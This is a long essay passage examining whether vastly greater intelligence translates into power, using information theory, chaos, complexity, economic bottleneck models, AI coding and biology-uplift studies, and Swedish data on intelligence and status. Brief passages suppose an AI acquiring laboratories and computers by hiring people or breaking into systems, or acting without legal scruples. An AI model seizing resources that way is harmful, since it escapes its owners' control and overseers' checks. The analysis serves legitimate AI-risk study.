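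Kelly therefore looked for the fraction *f* of capital that makes the gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. Each win multiplies his capital by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. If the signal is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p*, the growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

*G* = *q* log₂(1 + *f*) + *p* log₂(1 − *f*)

This growth rate is largest when *f* = *q* − *p*, where it equals 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*, the mutual information between the signal and the result. No fixed fraction does better in the long run, so each bit of information gives at most one doubling of the bettor's money.

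| Signal is right | Information per bet | Share of capital to bet | Typical growth over ten bets | Average gain on a fixed $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0% | none | $0 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 50% | 3.7 times | $0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 80% | 40 times | $0.80 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1,024 times | $1.00 |

The result also holds for events with many possible outcomes. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the information still equals the increase in growth rate from the wire.

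In the theorem, the growth rate of the gambler's money, not the amount, is at most proportional to information, so a modest advantage in knowledge can compound into a very large advantage in wealth. A gambler whose signal is right 90% of the time has only 0.34 bits more information per bet than one whose signal is right 75% of the time, but after 100 bets the better-informed gambler will typically be about 20 billion times richer. In practice, no bookmaker could pay out such sums, and any sensible one would change the odds long before then.

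Kelly said that his result requires the gambler to be able to reinvest his profits and choose how much he bets. His counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar each week but not reinvest his winnings. With a perfect wire, this man is $100 richer after 100 weeks. A gambler who received the same information, started with one dollar and could reinvest would have 2^100 dollars, and the difference is entirely due to what each man is allowed to do with the information.

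The LessWrong post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* suggests that most important decisions may be missing so much information that a vastly more intelligent mind would pick an action with a 48% chance of success where a human would pick one with 45%. That would be a small gain for a single decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions of equal importance, however, the better mind would average 30 more successes and would come out ahead about nine times in ten. Over 10,000, it would almost always come out ahead, and if earlier successes provided resources for later attempts, its lead would compound. This reason for doubt is therefore strongest for outcomes that depend on a few large gambles, such as a war, and much weaker for trading or research.

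### Control with and without measurement

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related bound for controllers. To control a system is to bring it to a chosen state whichever state it started in, and this means reducing the uncertainty about where it will end up. Some controllers do this blind. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Other controllers, such as a thermostat, measure first and then choose an action. The bound is

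entropy removed ≤ most entropy that blind control could remove + mutual information between controller and system

Suppose the system starts with entropy *H* and the controller's measurement carries *I* bits about it. On average, *H* − *I* bits of uncertainty remain after the measurement. The controller is now like a blind controller facing a narrower range of possibilities, so its action can remove no more uncertainty than the most that blind control can ever remove. Each bit of measurement therefore adds at most one bit of control.

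Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a system that is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a blind controller achieves nothing, because flipping an unknown bit gives another unknown bit. A controller that knows the state can always bring the system to 0, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is right 75% of the time, the system ends up in state 0 with probability 75%, and the controller has removed 0.19 bits. This is the same number as for Kelly's gambler with an equally reliable wire.

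The bound also shows how force can replace knowledge. If the blind controller has a reset button that sends the system to 0 from either state, it can remove the whole bit without measuring anything. Similarly, someone who can cut the electricity to a building can stop every machine inside without knowing what they are doing. A less informed party with such a switch may therefore have more control than a better informed one without it, so Turing's remark about turning off the power has a serious basis.

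The slogan "one bit of knowledge, one bit of control" overstates this theorem. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a switch certain to be in the wrong position also has no entropy. The bound also covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps "very weak", because it leaves out the controller's memory of earlier measurements, and some strategies may exceed it.

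### Bits of unequal worth

Kelly's analysis and Touchette and Lloyd's both count only information about the thing one is betting on or controlling, and both fix the available actions in advance. Without those restrictions, the number of bits is a very poor guide to power. A random password of ten lowercase letters contains 47 bits, while a library of a million books contains trillions. But if the password opens a company's bank account and the library contains railway timetables from the last century, the password gives a thief more power.

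Even bits about the same thing can differ in usefulness. Suppose someone learns the first five letters of that password, which is exactly half the information, or 23.5 bits. About 12 million possibilities remain. If the account locks after three wrong attempts, the five letters are almost useless. If there is no lock and a computer can try thousands of passwords a second, they are nearly as useful as the whole password.

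Information can also be useless because it does not change what anyone does. A surgeon who operates only when she is at least 80% sure of a diagnosis gains nothing from a test that raises her confidence from 50% to 75%, but a test that raises it to 90% changes her decision. In such cases the value of knowledge jumps at a threshold instead of rising in proportion to how much is known.

In the extreme case, no useful action is available. A gambler banned by every bookmaker earns nothing from a wire that sends him every result in advance without error, and a controller that can only leave the system alone removes no entropy, however accurately it measures the state. Kelly thought the most general way to value a signal was to specify how bad each error would be. He didn't use this approach because how bad an error is generally depends on things outside the communication system, so no formula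 based on information alone could give the value.

A given amount of knowledge therefore doesn't give a fixed amount of power. A mind that knows a million times as much as a human need not be a million times as powerful, though it might gain a great deal of power from learning one short secret.

### Chaos and the cost of foresight

Some of the most valuable information is about the future, but it is extremely hard to get for chaotic systems, in which small differences in the present state grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and considers a forecast useless once the error exceeds 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so her forecasts are useful for ten days.

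In general, if the initial error is *e*, the largest tolerable error is *E* and the doubling time is *T*, the horizon is

*T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

Instruments ten times as precise would extend her forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days, and instruments a thousand times as precise would extend it by about 20 days. To forecast a full year ahead, she would need measurements more than 10^53 times as precise as her present ones, which is physically absurd. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems.

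The length of a useful forecast still grows in proportion to the number of bits of precision, at two days per bit, but each extra bit requires halving the measurement error. A better mind could improve the forecaster's model and get more out of her instruments, which may help a good deal if her methods are poor, but it could not recover decimal places that nobody measured. People can make themselves unpredictable in a similar way. If someone chooses between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a fair die, a superintelligence that cannot see the die wins one round in three on average.

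The natural reply is that agents rarely need to predict a system in detail to get what they want from it. They can steer it, damp its fluctuations or build things that work whatever it does.

Steering works because an agent that keeps measuring can correct small errors before they grow. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to a known technique for a simple chaotic equation, in which a controller waits until the system wanders near the target and then keeps it there with slight nudges. The nudges fail without measurements, because nearby states drift apart whichever nudge is used. The controller's measurements must supply at least as many bits per step as the system's instability destroys. If errors double every two days, that is one bit every two days. Holding such a system in place for 60 days takes at least 30 bits, which can come from a crude instrument read repeatedly. Forecasting it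 60 days further ahead without touching it also takes 30 bits, but all of them are needed at the start, which requires an instrument a billion times as precise.

That is a large saving, but it depends on constant access. A controller that loses contact with the system loses control within a few doublings. The controller also needs an actuator that is fast and strong enough. The atmosphere can drift off course in an enormous number of separate ways, each requiring its own measurements and nudges, and no existing machine could supply them.

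Turbulent flow is chaotic, but an engineer can damp it to reduce drag on a surface without knowing where each eddy will be. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats controlling such flows as reducing uncertainty about the controlled state, given the sensor readings and the actuators' actions. It applies the theory to opposition control, which pushes fluid at the wall against the motion detected nearby.

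Building around a system may not require a forecast. People put roofs on their houses and store grain without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next year. They need to know roughly how much it can rain, but that is a statistical fact and much easier to learn than the weather on a particular day. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but a much weaker one to plans that work under many possible futures and that a mind can revise as it goes.

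### Searches that grow too large

Chaos limits what a mind can learn from imperfect data, but even a mind with all the data faces limits on what it can work out, because of computational complexity. The standard example is the 3-SAT puzzle. There are *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies positions for three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its specified position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition, or show that none exists.

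Checking a proposed setting is quick, but *n* switches have 2^*n* possible settings. At a trillion checks per second, trying every setting takes about 19 minutes for 50 switches and 40 billion years for 100. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more switches in the same time. Cleverer methods are much faster because they don't try every setting, but in the worst cases the time needed by all the practical ones still grows exponentially with the number of switches.

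Until recently, many computer scientists assumed that this was unavoidable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the worst cases of 3-SAT take at least 2^(*εn*) steps for some fixed *ε* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, then helped organise an independent review, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes as a public examination rather than a certification. A separate and simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), has since strengthened the case for the disproof. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say that the main ideas were their own.

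The improvement is tiny for practical purposes. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms replace the *n* in the exponent with something proportional to

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The ratio of this expression to *n* goes to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant, the ratio is still 0.31 when *n* is 2^1024. An older conjecture, from 1990, remains plausible and implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to *n*^0.99 or any fixed power of *n* below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many results built on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the older conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents.

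Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. Even in the most favourable case, and after his own improvements, the puzzle must have about 2^420 conditions, whereas the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin wrote the paper with help from Claude models, which calls for some caution, but he cites two other calculations that also give astronomical sizes.

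The episode weakens the case for treating complexity as a settled limit on superintelligence. AI systems overturned a limit that hundreds of papers had relied on, and the more famous conjecture that P differs from NP, which would rule out any efficient method for problems like 3-SAT, remains unproved. A superintelligence might find a fast algorithm for such problems, but only if one exists. Discovering that experts were wrong about the overturned limit has so far brought almost no gain. Impagliazzo told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that there would be no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field, although Williams thought the result opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

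A good answer is enough for many purposes, such as planning deliveries, and it can take far less work to find than a perfect one. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long, as Eurasia Review recounts. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so any improvement would be less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine.

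Approximation does not always help. A password with one wrong letter does not work, and designers of encryption try to make sure that a nearly correct key is useless too. For some problems, even getting close is hard. Brunner and colleagues show that if the 1990 conjecture holds, this is true of the version of 3-SAT that asks for a setting that meets as many conditions as possible. Guaranteeing more than some fixed percentage of the best score then takes nearly exponential time in the worst case. An agent facing an unbreakable cipher may still get the message by stealing the key or bribing the person who holds it, but that depends on access to people and places rather than on calculation.

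### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because even a mind far more intelligent than humans is bound by physics and mathematics. They list six kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it means for a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot outrun light, erasing information costs energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information |
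| Real time | Processes too complex to simulate precisely, such as organisms and economies, run at their own speed |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite space and energy, and making the others takes time and resources |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements restrict prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation |
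| Logic | No method can settle every mathematical question, or determine for every program whether it will eventually stop |

The list gives good reason to think that some things are impossible however intelligent a system is. It is much less useful for estimating what a superintelligence could do, as Genewein and colleagues say. The limits do not easily show whether such a system could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Complexity limits often describe the worst case, and methods that work well in practice can need far less computation. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems are counted.

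Several of these limits are also far above what humans can do. Light travels about three million times as fast as the quickest nerve signals, so the speed of light leaves a machine plenty of room to react sooner than a person can. Other limits, such as the doubling of errors in a chaotic system, may leave only a little room. In either case humans face the same limits, and power over others depends on how much more capable one side is than the other, not on how close the stronger side comes to omnipotence. A grain trader who can forecast a drought 17 days ahead knows almost nothing about next year's weather, but she can buy grain before rivals who see only ten days ahead know a drought is coming.

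## What else is needed besides intelligence

Most projects stall waiting for cells to grow, a part to arrive or an official to sign, long before they reach the limits of physics or mathematics. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about what AI could achieve if all goes well, Dario Amodei proposed taking such delays into account by asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

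Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the idea from economics. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and if it has run out of planes, another pilot adds very little. Economists call this a low marginal return to pilots. Amodei wants people to think about the marginal returns to intelligence too, and work out which other inputs run short once intelligence is abundant.

The system he has in mind is more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He doesn't believe that it would solve every problem within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little because data and society limit the speed of progress.

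### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that could hold such a system back. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A cancer cure may therefore take some minimum time, however clever its developers are. Luuk built the same delay into his simulation. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He also lists physical laws and the complexity of chaotic systems.

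Unlike the other factors, the fifth, constraints from humans, depends partly on the AI's motives. Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits hold back many technologies that work well, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples. He assumes an AI that would not want to break laws or hurt people to get results. A system without those scruples would have more options, though humans could still try to stop it.

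Amodei argues that these factors may stay fixed for a few weeks, but that over years intelligence can find ways around most of them. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals. Engineers could build the missing accelerator, and better science could make clinical trials shorter or cheaper. He therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less over time, though it will never get around physical laws.

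He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time. But he is very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because researchers have to repeat and refine some experiments several times, and each round takes a while.

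His reasons for thinking that biology lacks intelligence most are suggestive but not conclusive. The same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill, but successful scientists also get more money and better students. He also points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s and took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. But in the 1980s they knew of it only as an odd repeated pattern in bacterial DNA, and it took experiments to demonstrate, in 2007, that it belonged to an immune system. A better mind might have saved some of those 25 years, but it could not have worked out the answer from the data available in 1990.

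### How intelligence combines with physical inputs

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence and *P* the amount of physical input, such as laboratories, machines and hands. If both have equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*I*^*ρ* + ½*P*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

The number *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula assumes that *σ* stays the same however much of each input there is. If *σ* is below 1, the inputs are complements, like pilots and planes. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, like gas and electricity for heating a house.

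Suppose *P* is fixed at 1 and *I* starts at 1, so that output also starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2*I*/(*I* + 1), which never exceeds 2. With an elasticity of 2, it becomes (½√*I* + ½)², which has no upper limit.

| Elasticity | Ten times the intelligence | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

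To see why the ceiling is 2, suppose a project takes six months of thinking followed by six months of building. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes about six and a half months, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. If thinking takes no time, the six months of building remain, so the project goes twice as fast. The ceiling depends on the weights as well as the elasticity. If building made up a tenth of the project, instant thinking would make it ten times as fast.

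With an elasticity of 2, thinking can substitute for physical work, as when a car maker runs computer simulations instead of some of its crash tests. The formula then gives some output even with no physical input. That is reasonable for proving a theorem but not for building a bridge, so no single elasticity can be right for every task.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a more elaborate version of this formula to a whole economy. They wanted to turn the disagreement between AI researchers and economists about outcomes into one about measurable numbers. They divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely and in which AI can replace them completely. They assume that the two sectors are complements, so returns to intelligence saturate. Each addition of AI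 brings less than the one before, and output levels off unless the physical inputs also grow. If the sectors are substitutes, output can keep growing with AI alone.

Kording and Marinescu make clear that saturation follows from assuming the inputs are complements, so their conclusion depends on whether that assumption is right. They take their elasticity from research on labour and capital in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to how well AI can replace physical equipment. They also argue from history that computing became dramatically cheaper but raised economic growth only moderately. This is fair evidence about computers that needed people to tell them what to do, but weaker evidence about machines that can run a project. They allow that the elasticity could rise over time if technology turns physical tasks into virtual ones.

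### What happens when AI can do only some of the work

Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, uses a similar formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to work out how much faster research would go for the same budget. He treats research as a large set of tasks divided between machines and people. In his main examples the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. He bases this on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found about that value in the median field. That study looked at how people combine in teams, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, and Jones mostly treats that third as the machines' share.

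If every task that machines now do became infinitely productive, while people carried on with their own tasks as before, research would go 2.25 times as fast. In the thinking-and-building project, machine tasks take up a third of the time and a third of the money. Eliminating that time makes research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the saved money on more human work makes it 1.5 times as fast again. But no program can replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

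Research could speed up far more if AI also took over tasks from people. In Jones's model, infinitely capable machines could make research up to four times as fast if they took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, nine times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. At 99%, the same formula gives 22,500 times. AI that is brilliant at only a few tasks would therefore speed up research much less than AI that can do nearly all of them.

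These larger figures assume that all the other equipment becomes infinitely productive too. If half of it did not improve at all, the 225 would drop to about 18, and even an AI that took over every human task would make research only 36 times as fast. That is still more than Amodei predicts for biology, but no further increase in intelligence would raise this limit.

Jones opens his paper with Amodei's remarks on returns to intelligence and agrees with him that bottlenecks matter. They differ mainly over how much of the work AI could do. Jones calculates that if more than about half of human research tasks need a human body in a laboratory, Amodei's millions of AI geniuses would not make research ten times as fast. Amodei describes AI as a virtual biologist who does everything biologists do, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run. In Jones's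 model, only the robot-run experiments would count as automation, because the others still need people to carry them out.

Jones also treats the list of tasks as fixed, but a better mind might find a way to reach the same goal with fewer of them. AlphaFold, for instance, has spared biologists some of the experiments they once needed to find a protein's shape. Jones, however, cites AlphaFold to argue that a huge gain on one task has done little by itself to speed up drug design. Both points can be true, since finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

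### Whether intelligence can build what it lacks

Output has a ceiling in these models because something other than intelligence stays scarce. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence gives an output of 2*P*, so output then grows only as fast as physical input. If AI could double the stock of robots and laboratories every year, output would rise about a thousandfold in ten years, but it would only double if each doubling of the stock took ten years. People who agree that intelligence and physical inputs are complements can therefore still expect very different futures, because they disagree about how fast a very intelligent system could build the physical inputs.

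Yudkowsky's story of the soft-fingered animal supports the optimistic answer. The pessimistic answer is that every step from bare hands to steel took materials, energy and time. A factory that makes robots needs mines, power stations and permits before it produces its first robot. A mind that made fewer design mistakes would get through these steps faster, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of the delay comes from mistakes.

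Moderna's scientists and their government partners settled on a design for their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, thanks to years of earlier work on related viruses. Greater intelligence could hardly have shortened that step. Amodei estimates that testing and approval took nine months, far less than usual, and thinks two could have been enough. Regulators and companies moved faster because the need was urgent, money was available and the vaccines worked very well. This suggests that some delays are easier to shorten than they look, but that intelligence is often not what shortens them. A more intelligent designer could still help indirectly by producing drugs with large, obvious benefits, which need smaller trials.

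Even if the whole economy can grow only slowly, a single agent could acquire a much larger share of it. The formula treats physical input as something that people have to produce, but the world already contains many laboratories, factories and computers, and an agent could gain access to them by earning money, hiring people or breaking into systems. An agent that went from using a millionth of the world's laboratories to using a thousandth would multiply its own *P* a thousandfold without anyone building anything. The owners may well refuse access, and trust and authority then matter a great deal.

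### Evidence from software

Intelligence should turn into output more easily in software than in most fields, because a programmer needs little more than a computer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who had started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and compared what the two groups produced over the following 30 weeks.

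The researchers studied three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone on a task until they finish it. The researchers measured activity mainly by counting commits, which are saved batches of related changes. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or packaged versions users can install, rose by only 30%.

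| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Sets of changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Comparing 180% with 30% overstates the gap a little, because the 30% leaves out the effect of autonomous agents. These agents cannot publish a release themselves, so Demirer and colleagues could not measure their effect on releases. Without the agents, commits increase by about 140%, still several times the increase in releases.

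Since this was not an experiment, some developers may have adopted a tool when they were about to get busy anyway. To check, the researchers looked at people who adopted either of two products without AI features. Commits showed no lasting change after people adopted one product and rose by 23% after they adopted the other, far less than with the supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. From the autocomplete figures they estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. By their estimates, a tool that only wrote code would raise releases by only about 9%, even if it supplied unlimited code for free. Supervised agents have already raised releases by about 20%, because they also take on some of the work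 of later stages, such as helping developers prepare changes for review.

Another bottleneck comes after release, when apps have to find users. Developers submitted about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the middle of 2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

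These results are good evidence that a large gain on one task doesn't necessarily produce a similar gain in the finished product. They don't predict what would happen with far stronger systems, because in this period people still decided what to build, checked most of the code and published it. A system that did all of this well would not face the same bottleneck. Counting releases also misses quality, which the researchers could judge only indirectly. A far better programmer might publish much better programs without publishing more of them. Even so, people have only so many hours a day to spend on apps, however intelligent the programmer is.

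### Evidence from a biology laboratory

Laboratory work also requires physical skill, and it provides a test of Amodei's suggestion that an AI without a body could get experiments done by telling people what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

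The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This null result is very imprecise. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

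Other measures look somewhat better for AI. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the core tasks. 69% of people succeeded at it with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also completed more of the steps in nearly every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

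The trial can't separate the effects of participants' limited practical skill from those of the models' limited knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. But missing knowledge mattered too. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a better model might not do. Growing cells, which supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor, also turned out to be easier than experts expected.

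Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. Models have improved since the trial, and people may have become better at using them. A far more capable system might give correct instructions every time, watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, or hire a technician instead of relying on novices. The trial tested none of these possibilities. It also gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so it provides no evidence about whether an AI could help someone obtain them.

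## What differences among people and between species show

People differ in intelligence and in how much money and authority they gain, so records of their lives can show how closely the two are related. Some of the best records come from Sweden, where for decades the army tested almost every man at about age 18, before university or a career. Researchers have linked the scores to the men's later earnings and jobs. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and gave each man a grade from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed conscripts and graded traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

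### Earners, executives and politicians

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their average wages around age 40. Over most of the wage range, men who earned more had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, scores levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the average, which about one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

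The Finnish army ran similar tests, but *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found that average scores in Finland keep rising with earnings and rise fastest near the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored at about the 60th percentile of the test on average, men at the 90th at about the 68th, and the top 1% at about the 80th. Terviö and two co-authors later found much the same pattern in Norway, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In the 2023 note, Terviö considered several reasons why Sweden might differ, such as how each country separates wages from capital income, but none convinced him and he called the difference a mystery. The plateau may therefore be peculiar to Sweden or to the Swedish data.

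Even a real plateau would not show that extra intelligence stops helping. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how intelligent high earners are, not how much high intelligence adds to earnings. A blog post on the study, oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which skill improves everyone's chances, but luck also matters and early successes make later ones more likely. Because moderately skilled people far outnumber extremely skilled ones, most of those at the very top are moderately skilled people who were very lucky. Their average skill can be lower than that of people slightly further down, even though more skill would have improved anyone's chances.

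Pay is only a rough measure of power. A chief executive usually has more power than a dentist on the same salary, so it helps to look at positions of authority directly. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, was taller than 74%, and had a higher grade from the psychologist than 92%. His income was higher than that of 99.9% of the population.

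Adams and colleagues also estimated how much weight each trait carries in predicting who becomes a chief executive: 58% for the psychologist's personality grade, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. So Patel's guess that extreme power may correlate less with intelligence than with height looks wrong for Swedish chief executives, although personality matters more than either.

When the three traits are combined using these weights, the median head of a large company is in the top 5%. More than 60,000 men had a better combination. Many of them became doctors or academics and may never have wanted to run a company, but those who were managers below that level outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. The army's tests mostly did not measure what gets someone to the top, and Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of these executives' pay premium to the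 three traits.

Pay sometimes depends on where a person works. In finance, it has risen sharply over recent decades. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found no evidence in Swedish data that people in finance had become more able, either on average or at the top. They think finance workers were getting a share of rising rents, meaning income beyond what was needed to keep them in their jobs.

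Politics is a closer match for power over others. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the army's scores to records of more than 200,000 people who stood for office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. Unsuccessful candidates for local councils scored a little above average, councillors scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Elected politicians scored much higher than their brothers. That gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so family background explains less than half of their advantage.

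Doctors, rather than politicians, had the highest cognitive scores in the comparison. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had among the lowest grades for leadership. Scores also did not always rise with power. Mayors scored lower than members of parliament, although Dal Bó and colleagues report that people commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Swedish municipalities run the schools and the care of the elderly.

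The following table converts the results to the usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The conversion assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Group of Swedish men | Approximate IQ | Men who score higher than this |
|---|---|---|
| Earners above about €60,000 a year (average) | 115 | 16% |
| Heads of large companies (median) | 114 | 17% |
| Members of parliament (average) | 113 | 20% |
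| Mayors (average) | 110 | 25% |

These are good scores, but hundreds of thousands of Swedish men have better ones. None of these studies was an experiment, so even this modest link may be partly due to things that tend to go with intelligence, such as better schooling.

### Why these results don't extend to far greater intelligence

The Swedish data are not evidence that a superintelligence would also gain little from its intelligence, because a correlation depends on how much people differ in intelligence compared with how much they differ in everything else that matters.

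Suppose a person's power is the sum of intelligence and everything else, such as wealth, charisma and luck, and that the two are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The correlation between intelligence and power is then 1/√5, or about 0.45, and differences in power among people come mostly from everything else. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in intelligence and one below in everything else has less power than average.

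If we now add a mind that is average in everything else but ten standard deviations above the human mean in intelligence, about 30,000 people in a world of eight billion would still have more power than it. At twenty standard deviations, it would probably have more power than any human. Each extra unit of intelligence adds as much power as it does among people, but this mind is much further above the average than any person is.

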